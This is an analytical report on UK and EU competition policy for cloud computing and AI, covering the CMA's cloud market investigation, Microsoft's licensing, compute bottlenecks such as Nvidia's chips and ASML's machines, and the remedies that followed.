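Many businesses use Windows Server, the database program SQL Server and other Microsoft software in the cloud. They can run it on Azure or on a rival's service, but the group found that Microsoft's terms often made the rival's service more expensive or worse. In some cases AWS and Google paid Microsoft more for the software than Microsoft charged its own cloud customers. Most customers who already had a licence for the products concerned could not use it on AWS or Google's cloud.

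Suppose Microsoft charges an Azure customer £80 for a piece of software and charges AWS £100. AWS can match the Azure price only by absorbing the £20 difference, even if its computing is just as good and costs no more to provide. Competition lawyers call this partial foreclosure, meaning that the rival stays in the market but competes less effectively.

In its provisional decision, the group asked whether Microsoft had the ability and incentive to harm rivals in this way, and what effect its conduct had. The ability came from Microsoft's market power in the software, because many customers could not or would not replace it. The final decision also relied on estimates of AWS's and Google's profit margins, which were consistent with partial foreclosure, and on the fact that customers used some Microsoft products much more on Azure than on other clouds.

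The usage figures alone can't prove the case, because a business that prefers Microsoft's software might also prefer its cloud for reasons unrelated to the licences. The group therefore concluded only that the licences explained at least part of the very large difference. Combined with the evidence on prices and licence restrictions, this seems reasonable on the balance of probabilities.

This is the part of the case that most resembles abuse of dominance. But an abuse case would have required the CMA to prove that Microsoft was dominant in at least one relevant software market. In the market investigation, the group could find "significant market power" where Microsoft's shares were moderate to high, and consider how the licences interacted with other features of the cloud market.

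The group found three adverse effects on competition. Concentration and barriers to entry gave AWS and Microsoft significant market power. Technical and commercial barriers to switching locked customers in. Microsoft's licensing weakened AWS and Google as competitors. The group therefore found that AWS had too much market power and was also harmed by Microsoft's. It then recommended that the CMA consider using its separate digital-markets powers.

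### What the group said about AI

Some cloud providers told the group that AI was changing how they competed. Microsoft repeated the argument after the final decision, and ITPro's *‘Misses the mark’: Microsoft, AWS hit out at CMA cloud competition report* covers the companies' reactions. If AI gives customers a new reason to choose a provider, a company's position in ordinary cloud services may be a poor predictor of its future.

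The group considered two ways this might happen, through cloud companies' rental of servers with accelerators and through their sale of access to AI models. It decided that the accelerator business was not yet having much effect on ordinary cloud services because one can't replace the other. A retailer that runs its website on standard servers gains nothing from a cheap cluster of AI chips. Few customers, mostly model developers, were renting accelerated compute, and a company that succeeded in this business would also face high barriers to entering the rest of the market.

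Sales of access to AI models were growing but were still a small part of the cloud companies' revenue. AI played a limited role in customers' choice of provider, and selling customers access to a model gave providers limited scope to sell them additional ordinary cloud services. The group expected both to become more important.

Microsoft, AWS and Google were all strong in accelerated compute and AI services, partly through their partnerships with model developers, while other cloud providers were significantly weaker. The group did not predict whether AI would help or hurt any one of the three. It said the effect on their relative strength would depend on what customers wanted and whether demand for AI led them to buy other services from the same provider. On this evidence, AI seemed more likely to change the ranking among the three than to let smaller companies catch up.

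The decision is a limited guide to competition in AI compute. The group examined how accelerators affected the market for ordinary cloud services, and none of its three findings concerns the terms on which AI developers rent accelerators. Its evidence about customers' use of AI also dates from 2025 at the latest, and the group expected that use to change.

### What if the CMA investigated frontier AI models?

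To open a market investigation into the most capable foundation models, the CMA would only need reasonable grounds to suspect harm to competition. It could probably find those grounds in its own 2024 report. A final decision that competition is being harmed would be much harder to reach.

The outcome of an investigation might depend heavily on how the authority defines the market. Authorities often ask whether a single company that controlled all the products in a proposed market could profitably raise their prices by 5 or 10%. If one company owned every frontier model and raised prices by 10%, a business that uses AI to sort emails would probably move to a cheaper model, while one that uses it for difficult programming might pay the higher price. If enough customers switched to make the increase unprofitable, the market would include weaker models and have many more sellers. The CMA could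 also treat programming tools and consumer chatbots as separate markets.

The CMA could then allege several structural features of the market. Training a frontier model, like building a data centre, involves a large sunk cost, which may limit the number of developers. The CMA could also cite the large technology companies' hold on computing, data and expertise, which it described in 2024.

Partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers would count as conduct. The CMA would have to show that they restrict competition, for example by preventing a rival developer from getting computing power on similar terms. Many of these partnerships help a developer to compete. The group's decision on discounts for committed spending also suggests that an agreement would pass the test if rivals could profitably match it.

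The way companies distribute their models may be easier to challenge. Microsoft, for example, has built Copilot into Office, and the law would let the CMA consider this even though office software is a different market. A single investigation could also cover several markets if all the alleged features were conduct. Users' histories are another possible feature. *A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, identifies access to these histories as a potential bottleneck, since someone whose assistant has learned their preferences over two years may not want to start again with another.

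The CMA could not treat poor safety testing as a feature that harms competition merely because it was dangerous. If developers cut their testing to launch before their rivals, the CMA would have to explain how this restricted competition, even though competition might well have caused it.

Developers would probably reply that new companies keep entering and prices keep falling. Entry is the better defence, because if new developers regularly reach the frontier and take customers from the leaders, it is difficult to argue that training costs keep them out. Entry further down the market is less relevant if the new models are no substitute for the best ones. The growing number of models did not reassure the CMA in 2024.

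Falling prices are weaker evidence of competition because costs may be falling faster. Suppose the cost of answering a set of questions drops from £10 to £1 and the price drops from £12 to £3. Customers pay 75% less, but the developer's mark-up over cost has risen from 20% to 200%. The test compares today's price with the price in a well-functioning market, which in this example might be close to £1.20. In the cloud investigation, some prices had fallen and customers praised the providers' innovation, but the authority still found harm to competition.

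However, the CMA would struggle to repeat its profitability analysis for any AI developer that spends more than it earns. It didn't calculate a return for Google's cloud business because the result would historically have been negative. Losses could come from intense competition, or from a race to build a position that will later be hard to challenge. The CMA would have to rely on other evidence, such as whether customers switch when a better model appears and whether the same companies stay ahead for several years.

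A case against model developers based on concentration alone would probably fail, because new developers reach the frontier quickly and customers switch often. Those facts would be a weaker defence against a case about distribution or partnerships, because a market with many good models can still have only a few ways to reach customers. The CMA would have a better chance with a narrow investigation of those arrangements than with a claim that the whole market for frontier models doesn't work.

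## Which compute bottlenecks are competition problems

A compute bottleneck (a stage where few suppliers or little capacity limit everything after it) can exist without any failure of competition. The supply of compute still looks like an easier target for competition authorities than AI models, because at several stages one company has most of the market. But authorities know less about this end of the chain. The OECD notes that the authorities' studies have concentrated on cloud services and AI models, and sees room for deeper work on the stages before them.

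### Four causes of a bottleneck

What an authority can do about a bottleneck depends on its cause.

| Cause | Example | Could a market investigation find harm to competition? | Who could act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct that excludes rivals | A chip company serves customers first if they also buy its other products | Yes, if rivals lose sales they could otherwise have won | A competition authority, through an order or an abuse case |
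| High fixed costs and know-how | Only one company can build a certain machine | Yes, even if nobody did anything wrong | An authority can make access or switching easier; governments can fund new suppliers |
| Physical shortage | Every supplier has sold out, and a new factory takes years | Not from the shortage alone | Suppliers, investors, network operators and planners |
| Limits set by governments | A state bans exports of advanced chips | Possibly, but the authority can't change the law | The government that set the limit |

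The BAA inquiry is a precedent for treating a government measure as a competition problem. The Competition Commission counted the planning system and parts of government policy among the features that held back competition between airports, but it could only recommend that ministers change them.

Suppose customers want 150,000 accelerators and the leading supplier can make 100,000. If every other supplier has sold out too, the main cause of the bottleneck is a shortage. If a rival has 20,000 unsold chips, an authority would ask customers why they don't buy them. Some may answer that their software doesn't run on the rival's chips, which points to know-how and the cost of switching. Others may fear that the leader will delay their next order if they buy elsewhere, which would be evidence of exclusion. A few may be in countries where the law forbids the purchase.

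Shortages and market power can also reinforce one another. A supplier's threat to delay deliveries only works while chips are scarce. A supplier with market power might prolong a shortage by expanding slowly, so an authority would check whether it was adding capacity as fast as equipment and staff allowed. If high prices came only from a shortage, they should fall once new factories open.

### The main bottlenecks

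The figures below for chips, manufacturing and memory come from the OECD. The cloud shares come from *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets* (Küsters and Kullas, 2026), an assessment for the Centre for European Policy, a think tank. The grid delays come from *Energy and Data Centers* (Binchet, Cousin and colleagues, 2026).

| Bottleneck | Size | Likely main cause | What else may contribute |
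|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's accelerators and software | Over 80% of the graphics processors used for AI | Know-how and switching costs | Shortage; possibly exclusion |
| Advanced chip fabrication | TSMC has about 90% of contracts for the most advanced chips | Fixed costs and know-how | Shortage |
| Advanced lithography | ASML is the only supplier | Fixed costs and know-how | Export controls |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix has over half the market | Fixed costs and shortage | Possibly coordination between three suppliers |
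| Reserved cloud capacity | Three companies have 63% of the world cloud market | Shortage | Possibly exclusion |
| Grid connections | Waits of up to five to seven years in France, and into the 2030s in the UK and Ireland | Shortage | Government rules; possibly hoarding |
| Chips for China | Nvidia has 54% of the Chinese market and Huawei 28% | Export controls | Nvidia's know-how |

The fabrication share dates from 2024 and most of the others from 2025. Küsters and Kullas put Nvidia's share as high as 92%, but their source counts graphics cards for PCs, so the OECD's estimate is safer to use.

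### Nvidia's chips and software

Nvidia's gross margin is over 70%, which means that it spends less than $30 of every $100 in sales on producing what it sells, excluding research and other overheads. A margin this large is consistent with market power, but also with a scarce product that customers consider better than the alternatives.

Nvidia's software makes it harder for customers to switch to another supplier. Its CUDA programming tools, which let developers run AI calculations efficiently on Nvidia's chips, have become the industry standard, and Küsters and Kullas point out that switching can take substantial re-engineering. AMD, the closest rival, turned to AI chips later and has struggled to catch up, although it has since won a large supply deal with OpenAI.

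Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta design their own AI chips but mostly offer them only through their own cloud services, so a developer that wants Google's chips usually has to rent them from Google. The OECD reports that these specialised chips are expected to do better in inference, the running of a finished model, because it is simpler than training and customers care more about cost. An authority could compare how well Nvidia keeps its customers in training and in inference. If they stayed with Nvidia even for inference work that would run equally well on cheaper chips, CUDA would be a less convincing explanation for why they stay, and the authority should look harder at Nvidia's contracts.

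A market investigation could treat CUDA's incompatibility with other chips as a feature of the market, even if Nvidia designed it that way for good technical reasons. But Nvidia spent years building tools that developers wanted, and an order to share all of them might discourage other companies from doing the same. If the authority found that Nvidia used licence terms to prevent others from making CUDA programs run on rival chips, a narrower order could prohibit that.

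Competition authorities have at least three open cases against Nvidia. None is a market investigation, so each authority has to show that Nvidia broke a law or a binding condition before it can punish the company.

| Authority | Subject | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|
| French competition authority | Nvidia's conduct in AI chips | Near the end of the investigation in July 2026, with no date for a decision |
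| US Department of Justice | Acquisitions, investments, sales practices and pressure on customers | Under way in October 2026; may end without action |
| China's market regulator | Competition law and conditions attached to a 2020 takeover | Preliminary finding against Nvidia in September 2025; no final decision by early December 2026 |

The French case began with a raid on Nvidia's local offices in September 2023, during a wider inquiry into cloud computing. Stanciuc (2026), in *France’s antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*, adds that the authority warned about the industry's dependence on CUDA in its 2024 work on generative AI. There seems to have been no decision since July.

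The American case contains the clearest allegation of exclusion. Officials have looked into whether Nvidia offered customers more AI chips if they also bought its networking equipment and processors based on technology from Groq, a chip start-up. NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* attributes this account to two unnamed people, and Nvidia declined to comment.

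Suppose a cloud company needs 10,000 accelerators but can get only 6,000 unless it also buys Nvidia's network switches. It may buy the switches even if another company sells better ones for less, because it can't do without the accelerators. The other switch maker then loses the sale for a reason unrelated to its product.

To test the allegation, an authority would compare customers who placed similar orders at similar times and check whether those who bought the extra equipment got more chips. It would also have to consider innocent explanations, such as that Nvidia might serve a customer first because the customer's data centre is ready or because a complete system is easier to install.

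The Justice Department is also asking about Nvidia's deals. In 2025 Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its engineers, and LeMagIT's *Antitrust : le rapprochement entre Groq et Nvidia remis en question* (2026) reports that US authorities wonder whether the deal was a disguised takeover. The authorities have also asked whether Nvidia's planned $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face would give it control of a basic distribution point for AI. Nvidia says Hugging Face would keep working with other chip and cloud companies.

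Nvidia's financing of its customers is harder to classify. It has invested in CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, and has agreed that until 2032 it will buy any computing capacity CoreWeave can't sell. This helps a smaller company compete with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, but it may also make CoreWeave reluctant to buy AMD's chips. LeMagIT's *La menace d’un procès antitrust pèserait sur Nvidia* (2026) reports that such arrangements may expose Nvidia to an antitrust lawsuit. An authority would need to know whether the money came with a promise, written or not, to buy only from Nvidia.

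### Factories, machines and memory

TSMC's lead in chip fabrication seems to come mainly from cost and skill. The most advanced factories take years to build and are profitable only at very large scale. Samsung is the second-largest contract manufacturer, and Intel has reportedly begun large-scale production of its most advanced chips in the United States after investing $32 billion. If either succeeds, customers will have an alternative to TSMC, which a competition authority could not have created by order.

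ASML's position is even stronger. Its extreme ultraviolet machines print the tiny circuit patterns that the latest chips need, and neither Nikon nor Canon has managed to bring a competing machine to market. Splitting ASML would not produce two companies that can each make these machines, whereas an authority could order the sale of an airport because each airport could operate alone.

Some of ASML's deals might still interest a competition authority. ASML has bought several of its suppliers and holds 24.9% of a Carl Zeiss subsidiary that makes its optical parts. If a new company designed a rival machine and couldn't buy suitable optics because of an exclusive agreement, the authority would have a case about exclusion. But as long as no rival has a workable design, it is hard to argue that a lack of optics keeps competitors out.

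Three main companies make high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to an accelerator quickly enough to keep it busy. Their slow expansion might be suspicious, because each can see that prices stay high if nobody builds too much. Cartel law can't deal with this unless there is an agreement or some contact between them, but a market investigation can deal with it without either.

Caution could also explain slow expansion. Memory prices have repeatedly boomed and slumped, so a factory started during a boom may open during a slump. Coordination is also harder for suppliers because the products are less uniform than ordinary memory, with customers such as Nvidia ordering special versions. The OECD expects the danger of coordination to grow as AI hardware matures and becomes more standardised. An authority could ask whether each company's decisions made sense given its own forecasts, or only if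 it expected the other two to hold back too.

### Reserved computing and electricity

Large developers book computing capacity years ahead. Oracle, for example, has agreed to supply OpenAI with cloud computing worth $300 billion. The FTC's staff had warned that capacity reserved for one developer is unavailable to others. But the capacity may exist only because of a long contract, which a cloud company can borrow against to build a data centre.

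How much of its booked capacity the developer uses would be good evidence of whether the shortage is a competition problem. If it reserves 10,000 accelerators and keeps 9,500 busy, its rivals are short of capacity because demand is high. Suppose instead that it uses 6,000 and its contract stops the cloud company from renting out the rest. It may need some spare capacity for busy periods, but 4,000 idle chips would be hard to justify. The UK cloud investigation made no finding on the terms on which developers rent accelerators, so it did not settle this point.

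Electricity is becoming a similar constraint. Küsters and Kullas describe AI data centres that draw more than 100 megawatts and plans for sites that would draw ten times as much. They argue that only the largest companies can reliably secure enough power, through dedicated contracts with electricity producers.

The French authority's study of AI and energy treated access to electricity as a possible barrier to entry. As Binchet and colleagues summarise it, the authority was worried that large digital companies might get preferential supply deals, that established electricity suppliers might discriminate in long-term contracts, and that some companies might reserve more power or land than they need, any of which could shut out competitors.

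Most of the delay comes from a lack of infrastructure such as power lines, which would hold up new data centres even if every company competed fairly. Energy regulators and network operators can do more about this than a competition authority. For example, if a company books 500 megawatts of grid capacity and builds a data centre that uses 100, a rule that cancels unused bookings would free the other 400 without an 18-month investigation. In the UK, Ofgem oversees the connection rules and can also refer a market for investigation, so it could try changing the rules first.

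Data-centre construction fits ordinary competition law better. In November 2024 the European Commission raided companies in the sector that it suspected of agreeing not to hire one another's employees. The OECD also warns that so much building may attract bid rigging, in which supposed competitors decide in advance who will win a contract.

### Are foundation models a natural monopoly?

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more. Local water pipes are the usual example, since a second set would double the cost of digging up the streets. If frontier models were a natural monopoly, breaking up the leading developer would only make AI more expensive, and a regulator might do better to control the developer's prices and quality.

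Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, argued that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly. They expected strong competition among weaker models. Their argument about the frontier has five main premises:

1. Training a model is very expensive. They cited an estimate of more than $100 million for GPT-4.
2. Running a trained model is comparatively cheap, so the average cost of an answer falls as more people use it.
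3. One model can do many jobs with small adjustments, so a single developer can serve several industries for less than separate specialists could.
4. The first company in the market can keep its lead if it continues to invest heavily in products, marketing and distribution.
5. Newcomers have trouble getting enough data, computing power and skilled staff, and they can't easily copy methods that the leaders keep secret.

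The first two premises depend on the size of the market. Suppose training a model costs $1 billion and each unit of use costs another $1. If customers want a billion units, one developer can supply them at a cost of $2 per unit. If two developers each trained a model and split the sales, the cost would be $3 per unit. If customers want 100 billion units, one developer's cost is $1.01 per unit and two developers' is $1.02, so training a second model barely raises the cost.

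Vipra and Korinek thought the market might eventually include the entire economy. A market that large should have room for several developers, unless training costs grow as quickly as sales. Costs might grow that quickly, because a larger market gives each developer a reason to spend more on having the best model.

The evidence since 2023 counts most strongly against the fourth premise. In March 2024, when versions of GPT-4 topped a leading public ranking, Küsters and Kullas's first assessment was that this would be a winner-takes-most market. By November 2025 that dominance had largely gone. Anthropic's Claude had 42% of the market for AI coding tools, twice OpenAI's share, and Google's Gemini was strong in work with images and long documents. According to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence Markets* (2026), developers stay at the frontier of quality and price for only a few months.

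These specialisms also weaken the third premise. Using one model for many purposes may still save money, but customers seem willing to choose different developers for different jobs.

The evidence on costs is less clear. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained the model behind its successful R1 for a reported $5.6 million. Vipra and Korinek had already warned that such estimates usually leave out the experiments before the final training run, so the true cost of catching up was probably much higher. Computing power remains scarce, although newcomers have found ways around some data shortages by using text that other models generate, and former employees of DeepMind and Meta founded the French developer Mistral.

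A few very rich companies can also compete for the lead among themselves. Küsters and Kullas call the improvement since 2024 fragile, because the cost of the next generation of models could concentrate the market again. They cite research by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue on a service that gives access to many models. Its customers used closed models for 80% of their work, even though these cost six times as much as open ones on average. They sometimes chose a closed model when an open one was both cheaper and better. The service handles only about 1% of the market, but the result suggests that a good new model may not win customers quickly.

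Vipra and Korinek also described how their conclusion could come true later. If models became able to improve themselves, progress would be fast and sustained, and only companies that made even larger investments could hold on to a lead. The turnover so far doesn't rule this out.

For now, frontier AI looks like a small group of companies that keep overtaking one another. The natural monopoly argument fits advanced lithography better than it fits AI models. Nobody has overtaken ASML, which has enormous development costs, few customers and knowledge that its competitors have failed to reproduce.

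### Export controls and suppliers abroad

US export controls largely prohibit direct sales of Nvidia's most advanced processors to China. Alper reports in *Nvidia aurait reçu des assignations de la justice américaine sur la contrebande* that, until recently, Chinese companies could still use these processors through foreign data centres and cloud services. The controls may have helped Huawei win customers in China that Nvidia could no longer fully serve. As a result, Chinese buyers could have more suppliers but worse chips.

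Under the Enterprise Act, an order after a UK market investigation can cover a company's conduct abroad only if the company is British or carries on business in the UK. Nvidia sells to British customers, so the CMA could probably order it to stop tying products together in its UK sales, or to treat UK customers equally.

The CMA would find it much harder to reach the stages of the supply chain before Nvidia. ASML sells its most advanced machines to a handful of chip manufacturers, none of which uses them in Britain. Under the legal test, a firm's conduct also counts only if the firm buys or sells in the market under investigation, so ASML's conduct would not count in an inquiry into accelerators for UK customers. The CMA could describe the shortage of manufacturing capacity as a barrier to entry, but there would be no firm it could give an order to.

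Even an order that Nvidia obeyed might achieve little. The CMA could tell it to divide its UK deliveries fairly among customers, but would struggle to make it send more chips to Britain. Küsters and Kullas report deals for 120,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in the UK and 260,000 in South Korea. With so many other buyers, Nvidia could respond to strict British rules by selling elsewhere. An order about software might have more effect outside Britain, because a company may prefer changing its product worldwide to maintaining a separate British version.

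The Chinese case against Nvidia shows that a company can face incompatible demands from two governments. In 2020 China's regulator approved Nvidia's $7 billion purchase of Mellanox, an Israeli networking company, on condition that Nvidia continue to supply Chinese customers on non-discriminatory terms and keep its products compatible with those of competitors. The United States later restricted what Nvidia could sell in China. Reuters' *Selon un député, Nvidia a accepté de conserver ses technologies clés* reports that the regulator provisionally found that Nvidia had breached both the conditions and Chinese competition law. Nvidia says the findings concern its compliance with the American controls, which required it to supply China with less powerful products.

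China had leverage over Nvidia, a foreign company, because Nvidia wanted its approval for a deal. An authority running a market investigation lacks that leverage because the company isn't seeking anything from it. The OECD suggests that authorities consider coordinating their studies of these worldwide markets, which would at least give them better information but not the same powers. The US Justice Department has jurisdiction over Nvidia's headquarters but has to win a case in court. The CMA can issue orders itself, but its authority is firm only over what Nvidia does in Britain.

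## Remedies, and what followed the cloud investigation

The CMA had jurisdiction over Amazon and Microsoft in the cloud investigation because both sell to British customers. The inquiry group found three adverse effects on competition and could have ordered the companies to change. Instead, it recommended that the CMA use a different law, and by early December 2026 neither company was under a binding CMA order about its cloud services.

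### What the CMA can order

After a market investigation, the CMA can choose from the long list of orders in *Enterprise Act 2002, Schedule 8* (2002).

| Type of remedy | What the CMA can order | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct rules | End an agreement; ban tying, refusals to supply, discriminatory prices or favouring some customers | A chip company may not make customers buy its network switches to get accelerators |
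| Access and interoperability | Supply a product, or supply it to a set standard or in a set way | A cloud company must let customers manage its servers with a rival's tools |
| Information | Publish prices, costs or quantities, or stop publishing them | A cloud company must publish its charges for moving data |
| Price control | Regulate prices | A cap on those charges |
| Structural change | Run activities separately, stay out of an acquisition, or sell part of a business | A company must sell its cloud division |

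The CMA can control prices only if it identified them in its market report as needing action. It can appoint someone to monitor an order and settle disputes about it. Firms can avoid an order by offering undertakings, which are binding promises. Under section 164 of the Act, *Enforcement undertakings and orders under this Part*, undertakings can go beyond the list in Schedule 8.

A remedy also has to be proportionate. Under the CMA's guidelines, it must work, go no further than it needs to, be the least burdensome of the effective options, and not cause disadvantages out of proportion to its aim. If a cap on data charges would solve a problem, the CMA can't break up a company to solve it. But the Act requires the CMA to look for as complete a solution as is reasonable and practicable, so it shouldn't choose a mild remedy that leaves most of the harm in place.

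Structural remedies are the hardest to justify and often the slowest. BAA went to court to challenge the order to sell Stansted and didn't sell the airport until 2013, four years after the Competition Commission's decision.

### Why the inquiry group ordered nothing

The Act also lets an inquiry group recommend action by others. Groups usually do this when the solution needs a new law or a regulator's decision. In the cloud case, the group made its recommendation to the CMA's own Board, which sets the authority's priorities. It asked the Board to prioritise investigations into whether Microsoft and AWS should have strategic market status, a designation that lets the CMA set conduct rules for a powerful digital firm.

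According to the CMA's summary of the decision, the group's reasons were mostly about the difficulty of designing an order. An order might be too vague to enforce or too rigid to work, a problem known as specification risk. Suppose the CMA had ordered AWS to make 20 storage functions compatible with other clouds. If AWS replaced half of them two years later, the order would need rewriting. The digital-markets powers make it easier to monitor and adjust a rule, and to keep it in line with European rules such as the EU Data Act, which eases switching between clouds. The group accepted that its recommendation might not be followed but thought nothing else could deal with all three problems.

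This argument is convincing for interoperability, which involves hundreds of changing products, but less so for egress fees. In September 2025, less than two months after the decision, Microsoft capped its standard charges for moving data between clouds at cost, in the UK as well as the EU, in line with the Data Act. Such a rule could evidently be written. Microsoft's software licences fall in between. The CMA can ban discriminatory prices, but it would need to decide how to compare the wholesale price AWS pays with the retail price an Azure customer pays.

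The group could also have made an order on fees and a recommendation on the rest of the problem. Under the statutory time limit, an order would have been due by the end of January 2026 or, with an extension, the end of May.

### Strategic market status

The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 created strategic market status, or SMS. The CMA can designate a firm if it has both substantial and entrenched market power and a position of strategic significance in a digital activity linked to the UK. The firm's group must also have turnover of more than £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK. As with a market investigation, the CMA doesn't have to show that the firm did anything wrong.

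The CMA first investigates whether to designate the firm, which it says can take up to nine months. A designation lasts five years but imposes no remedy by itself. The CMA must then consult on conduct requirements, which are rules tailored to the firm, or a pro-competition intervention, which targets the cause of a problem. The CMA can fine a firm that breaks a binding rule up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

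Under section 51 of the 2024 Act, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Pro-competition orders* (2024), an order made after SMS designation can contain anything that an order after a market investigation could, including, in principle, the sale of a business. The CMA would first have to designate the firm and then carry out a further investigation into the particular problem.

### The Board chooses voluntary steps

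The CMA's Board decided on 25 March 2026 not to open SMS investigations into cloud services for the time being, and announced the decision on 31 March. The CMA's chair, Doug Gurr, who used to run Amazon's British business, recused himself. The Board would rely on voluntary changes by AWS and Microsoft and review them in six months. It would also open an SMS investigation into Microsoft's business software.

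The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) explains that the Board thought this combination would benefit customers fastest. Both companies had already agreed to deal with some of the problems over egress fees and interoperability, but Microsoft had made no material progress on licensing. An SMS investigation into its business software could deal with both licensing and Microsoft's power over the AI assistants people use at work. The Board was also following a government steer to support growth and use its powers flexibly and collaboratively. It kept the option of a formal cloud investigation.

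| Problem | AWS | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Fees for leaving | Free transfers for 180 days, up from 90 | Free transfers for 180 days, up from 60, including on its premium network |
| Fees for using several clouds | Transfers at cost, with a free tier on direct links to rivals | Transfers at cost, extended to the premium network |
| Connections between data centres | Links to Google almost immediately and to Microsoft by summer 2026 | Links to AWS by summer 2026 and to Google by early 2027 |
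| Requests for compatibility | Existing channels stay open | New channel for competitors within six months |
| Common standards | Work with the CMA so that UK customers benefit from EU standards | Apply in the UK the standards it adopts under the EU Data Act |

If the business in the earlier example finishes moving its 500 terabytes in time, the free transfer saves it the whole £25,000 charge. A business that uses two clouds will still pay for transfers, but only at cost. This second change may matter more, since so few customers switch completely. Neither change helps a business whose software won't run on another cloud. The Board hoped that AI coding agents would reduce the work of rewriting software, which seems plausible, but it admitted that the effect of the companies' steps on customer choice "remains to be seen".

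Some of these benefits originated with the EU. Microsoft had applied the Data Act's cap on transfer charges to UK customers before the Board met, and both companies' promises on standards depend on what the EU adopts. The CMA itself obtained longer switching periods and contractual rights for UK customers.

Slaughter and May's *CMA announces actions on business software and cloud services* describes the steps as non-binding. That is true between the companies and the CMA, which couldn't fine either company for breaking any of the promises. But both companies agreed to write the egress terms into UK contracts, so a customer could sue AWS for charging it to leave. It would be harder to sue if a promised connection to a rival's data centre arrived late.

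### Criticism of the decision

The law firm Macfarlanes set out the main legal objections in *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* (2026). Parliament had designed a sequence of investigation, designation and rules, with consultation at each stage. The CMA instead negotiated before any investigation, so competitors and customers had no formal role, and there is no statutory system for monitoring or enforcing the companies' promises. If the promises fail, the CMA will have to begin an SMS investigation just when it needs a quick remedy.

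Cloud companies were similarly divided. Mark Boost, head of the British provider Civo, said in ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon cloud practice changes spark mixed industry reaction* that voluntary arrangements outside the SMS system would have no real impact. In The Stack's *AWS, Azure offer data egress sweeteners at the point of a sword*, the Open Cloud Coalition, an industry group, asked the CMA to act swiftly if Microsoft and Amazon fell short.

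The CMA's reply is that customers get the changes sooner and the authority can still use its formal powers later. Steptoe's *UK Competition and Markets Authority accepts voluntary commitments* was optimistic about the CMA's turn towards deal-making, though the law firm called such an early settlement exceptional. Microsoft argued that there was less to fix. Its *Working constructively with the UK CMA to support customer choice* (2026) described the cloud market as intensely competitive and pointed out that Google had grown faster than either leader in the last quarter of 2025. But a small competitor can grow quickly and still be much smaller than the leaders for years.

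The CMA is right that negotiation was faster than designation would have been. An SMS investigation that began in April 2026 might have lasted until the end of the year, with conduct requirements later still. Negotiation is harder to defend when compared with the order that the inquiry group could have made in 2025. The CMA can't easily threaten to make that order now, because the market investigation has closed.

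Macfarlanes also wondered whether the CMA lacked staff or was under pressure from ministers to intervene less. The CMA's Digital Markets Unit had about 60 people, fewer than at the beginning of 2025, when the plan had been to reach 200. The firm noted that the CMA had imposed no binding conduct requirements in the regime's first 15 months. The CMA imposed the requirements on Google's search summaries later.

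On 16 October 2026, the CMA reported material progress. AWS and Microsoft had begun connecting their data centres with those of rivals, starting with Google, and had removed fees for customers who were leaving. The CMA wanted more from both companies, including on identity and access management, the systems that control which people and programs can use which data. A business with 2,000 employees may have to set up all their permissions again when it adds a second cloud. On 19 November, the CMA asked developers for evidence about these systems and about Kubernetes, widely used software for running applications in a similar way on different clouds (*Business software and cloud services*, 2026). It plans another update in spring 2027 and has still not ruled out an SMS investigation of cloud services.

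### The Microsoft business software case

The CMA opened the Microsoft investigation on 14 May 2026 and proposed to designate the company on 16 October. The proposal combines five activities: PC operating systems, server operating systems, office software such as Word and Excel, database software, and security software. More than a million British businesses and public bodies use these products.

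Microsoft objected that the five activities serve different purposes and face different competitors. Macfarlanes' *Windows Of Opportunity* (2026) explains that the CMA assessed each activity separately, provisionally found substantial and entrenched market power in all of them, and concluded that each strengthened the others. Microsoft also said that Copilot was a separate AI layer that didn't belong in the case. The CMA disagreed and treated Copilot as part of the office software. More than twice as many UK organisations used Copilot as used any alternative, and the CMA thought AI would probably strengthen Microsoft's position in office software.

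If the CMA designates Microsoft, it may require the company to charge fair and non-discriminatory prices for its software on any cloud, and to let customers take existing licences to a rival. The CMA would not have to designate Azure to do this, because it can treat cloud services as an "adjacent activity", a market outside the designation that Microsoft's power in business software can distort. It is also considering whether rival AI assistants should have the same functions within Office as Copilot and be prominent enough for users to find. Such rules would address how AI reaches customers, which the cloud investigation barely examined.

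The consultation has ended. According to the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026), the authority must make its final decision by 13 February 2027. That decision won't contain any conduct requirements, which the CMA would have to propose separately.

Matthew Sinclair of the Computer & Communications Industry Association complained in ITPro's *Microsoft’s business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator* that the CMA still had no timeline for action on licensing, even though it could have acted directly through its market investigation. The complaint is fair, although the association's members include Amazon and Google, which would gain from such action. The inquiry group had already found that the licences harm competition, and third parties told the CMA that the practices had not materially changed since.

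### The EU investigations of AWS and Azure

The EU's Digital Markets Act sets fixed obligations for gatekeepers, whereas the CMA tailors its rules to each firm. Most services qualify as gatekeepers through their size and number of users. AWS and Azure don't meet the numerical thresholds, so the Commission had to investigate whether they were important gateways anyway.

The Commission opened the two investigations on 18 November 2025 and aimed to finish them in about a year. It reached preliminary findings against both services in June 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *EU warns Amazon, Microsoft cloud dominance could hamper competition*, the Commission relied on the companies' size and investment, the cost of switching, and the range of products around each cloud. Amazon replied that more regulation could damage Europe's competitiveness, and Microsoft said the Commission had overlooked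 the growth of Google's cloud and AI services (Maruccia, *European Commission moves to designate Amazon and Microsoft as cloud gatekeepers*).

A final decision seemed close for several weeks. Stan (2026), in *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November*, relayed a Bloomberg report about a draft. CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper* cited two people with knowledge of the matter, who said on 30 November that the Commission was set to designate both services in the coming weeks. So designation was likely but not yet official in early December 2026.

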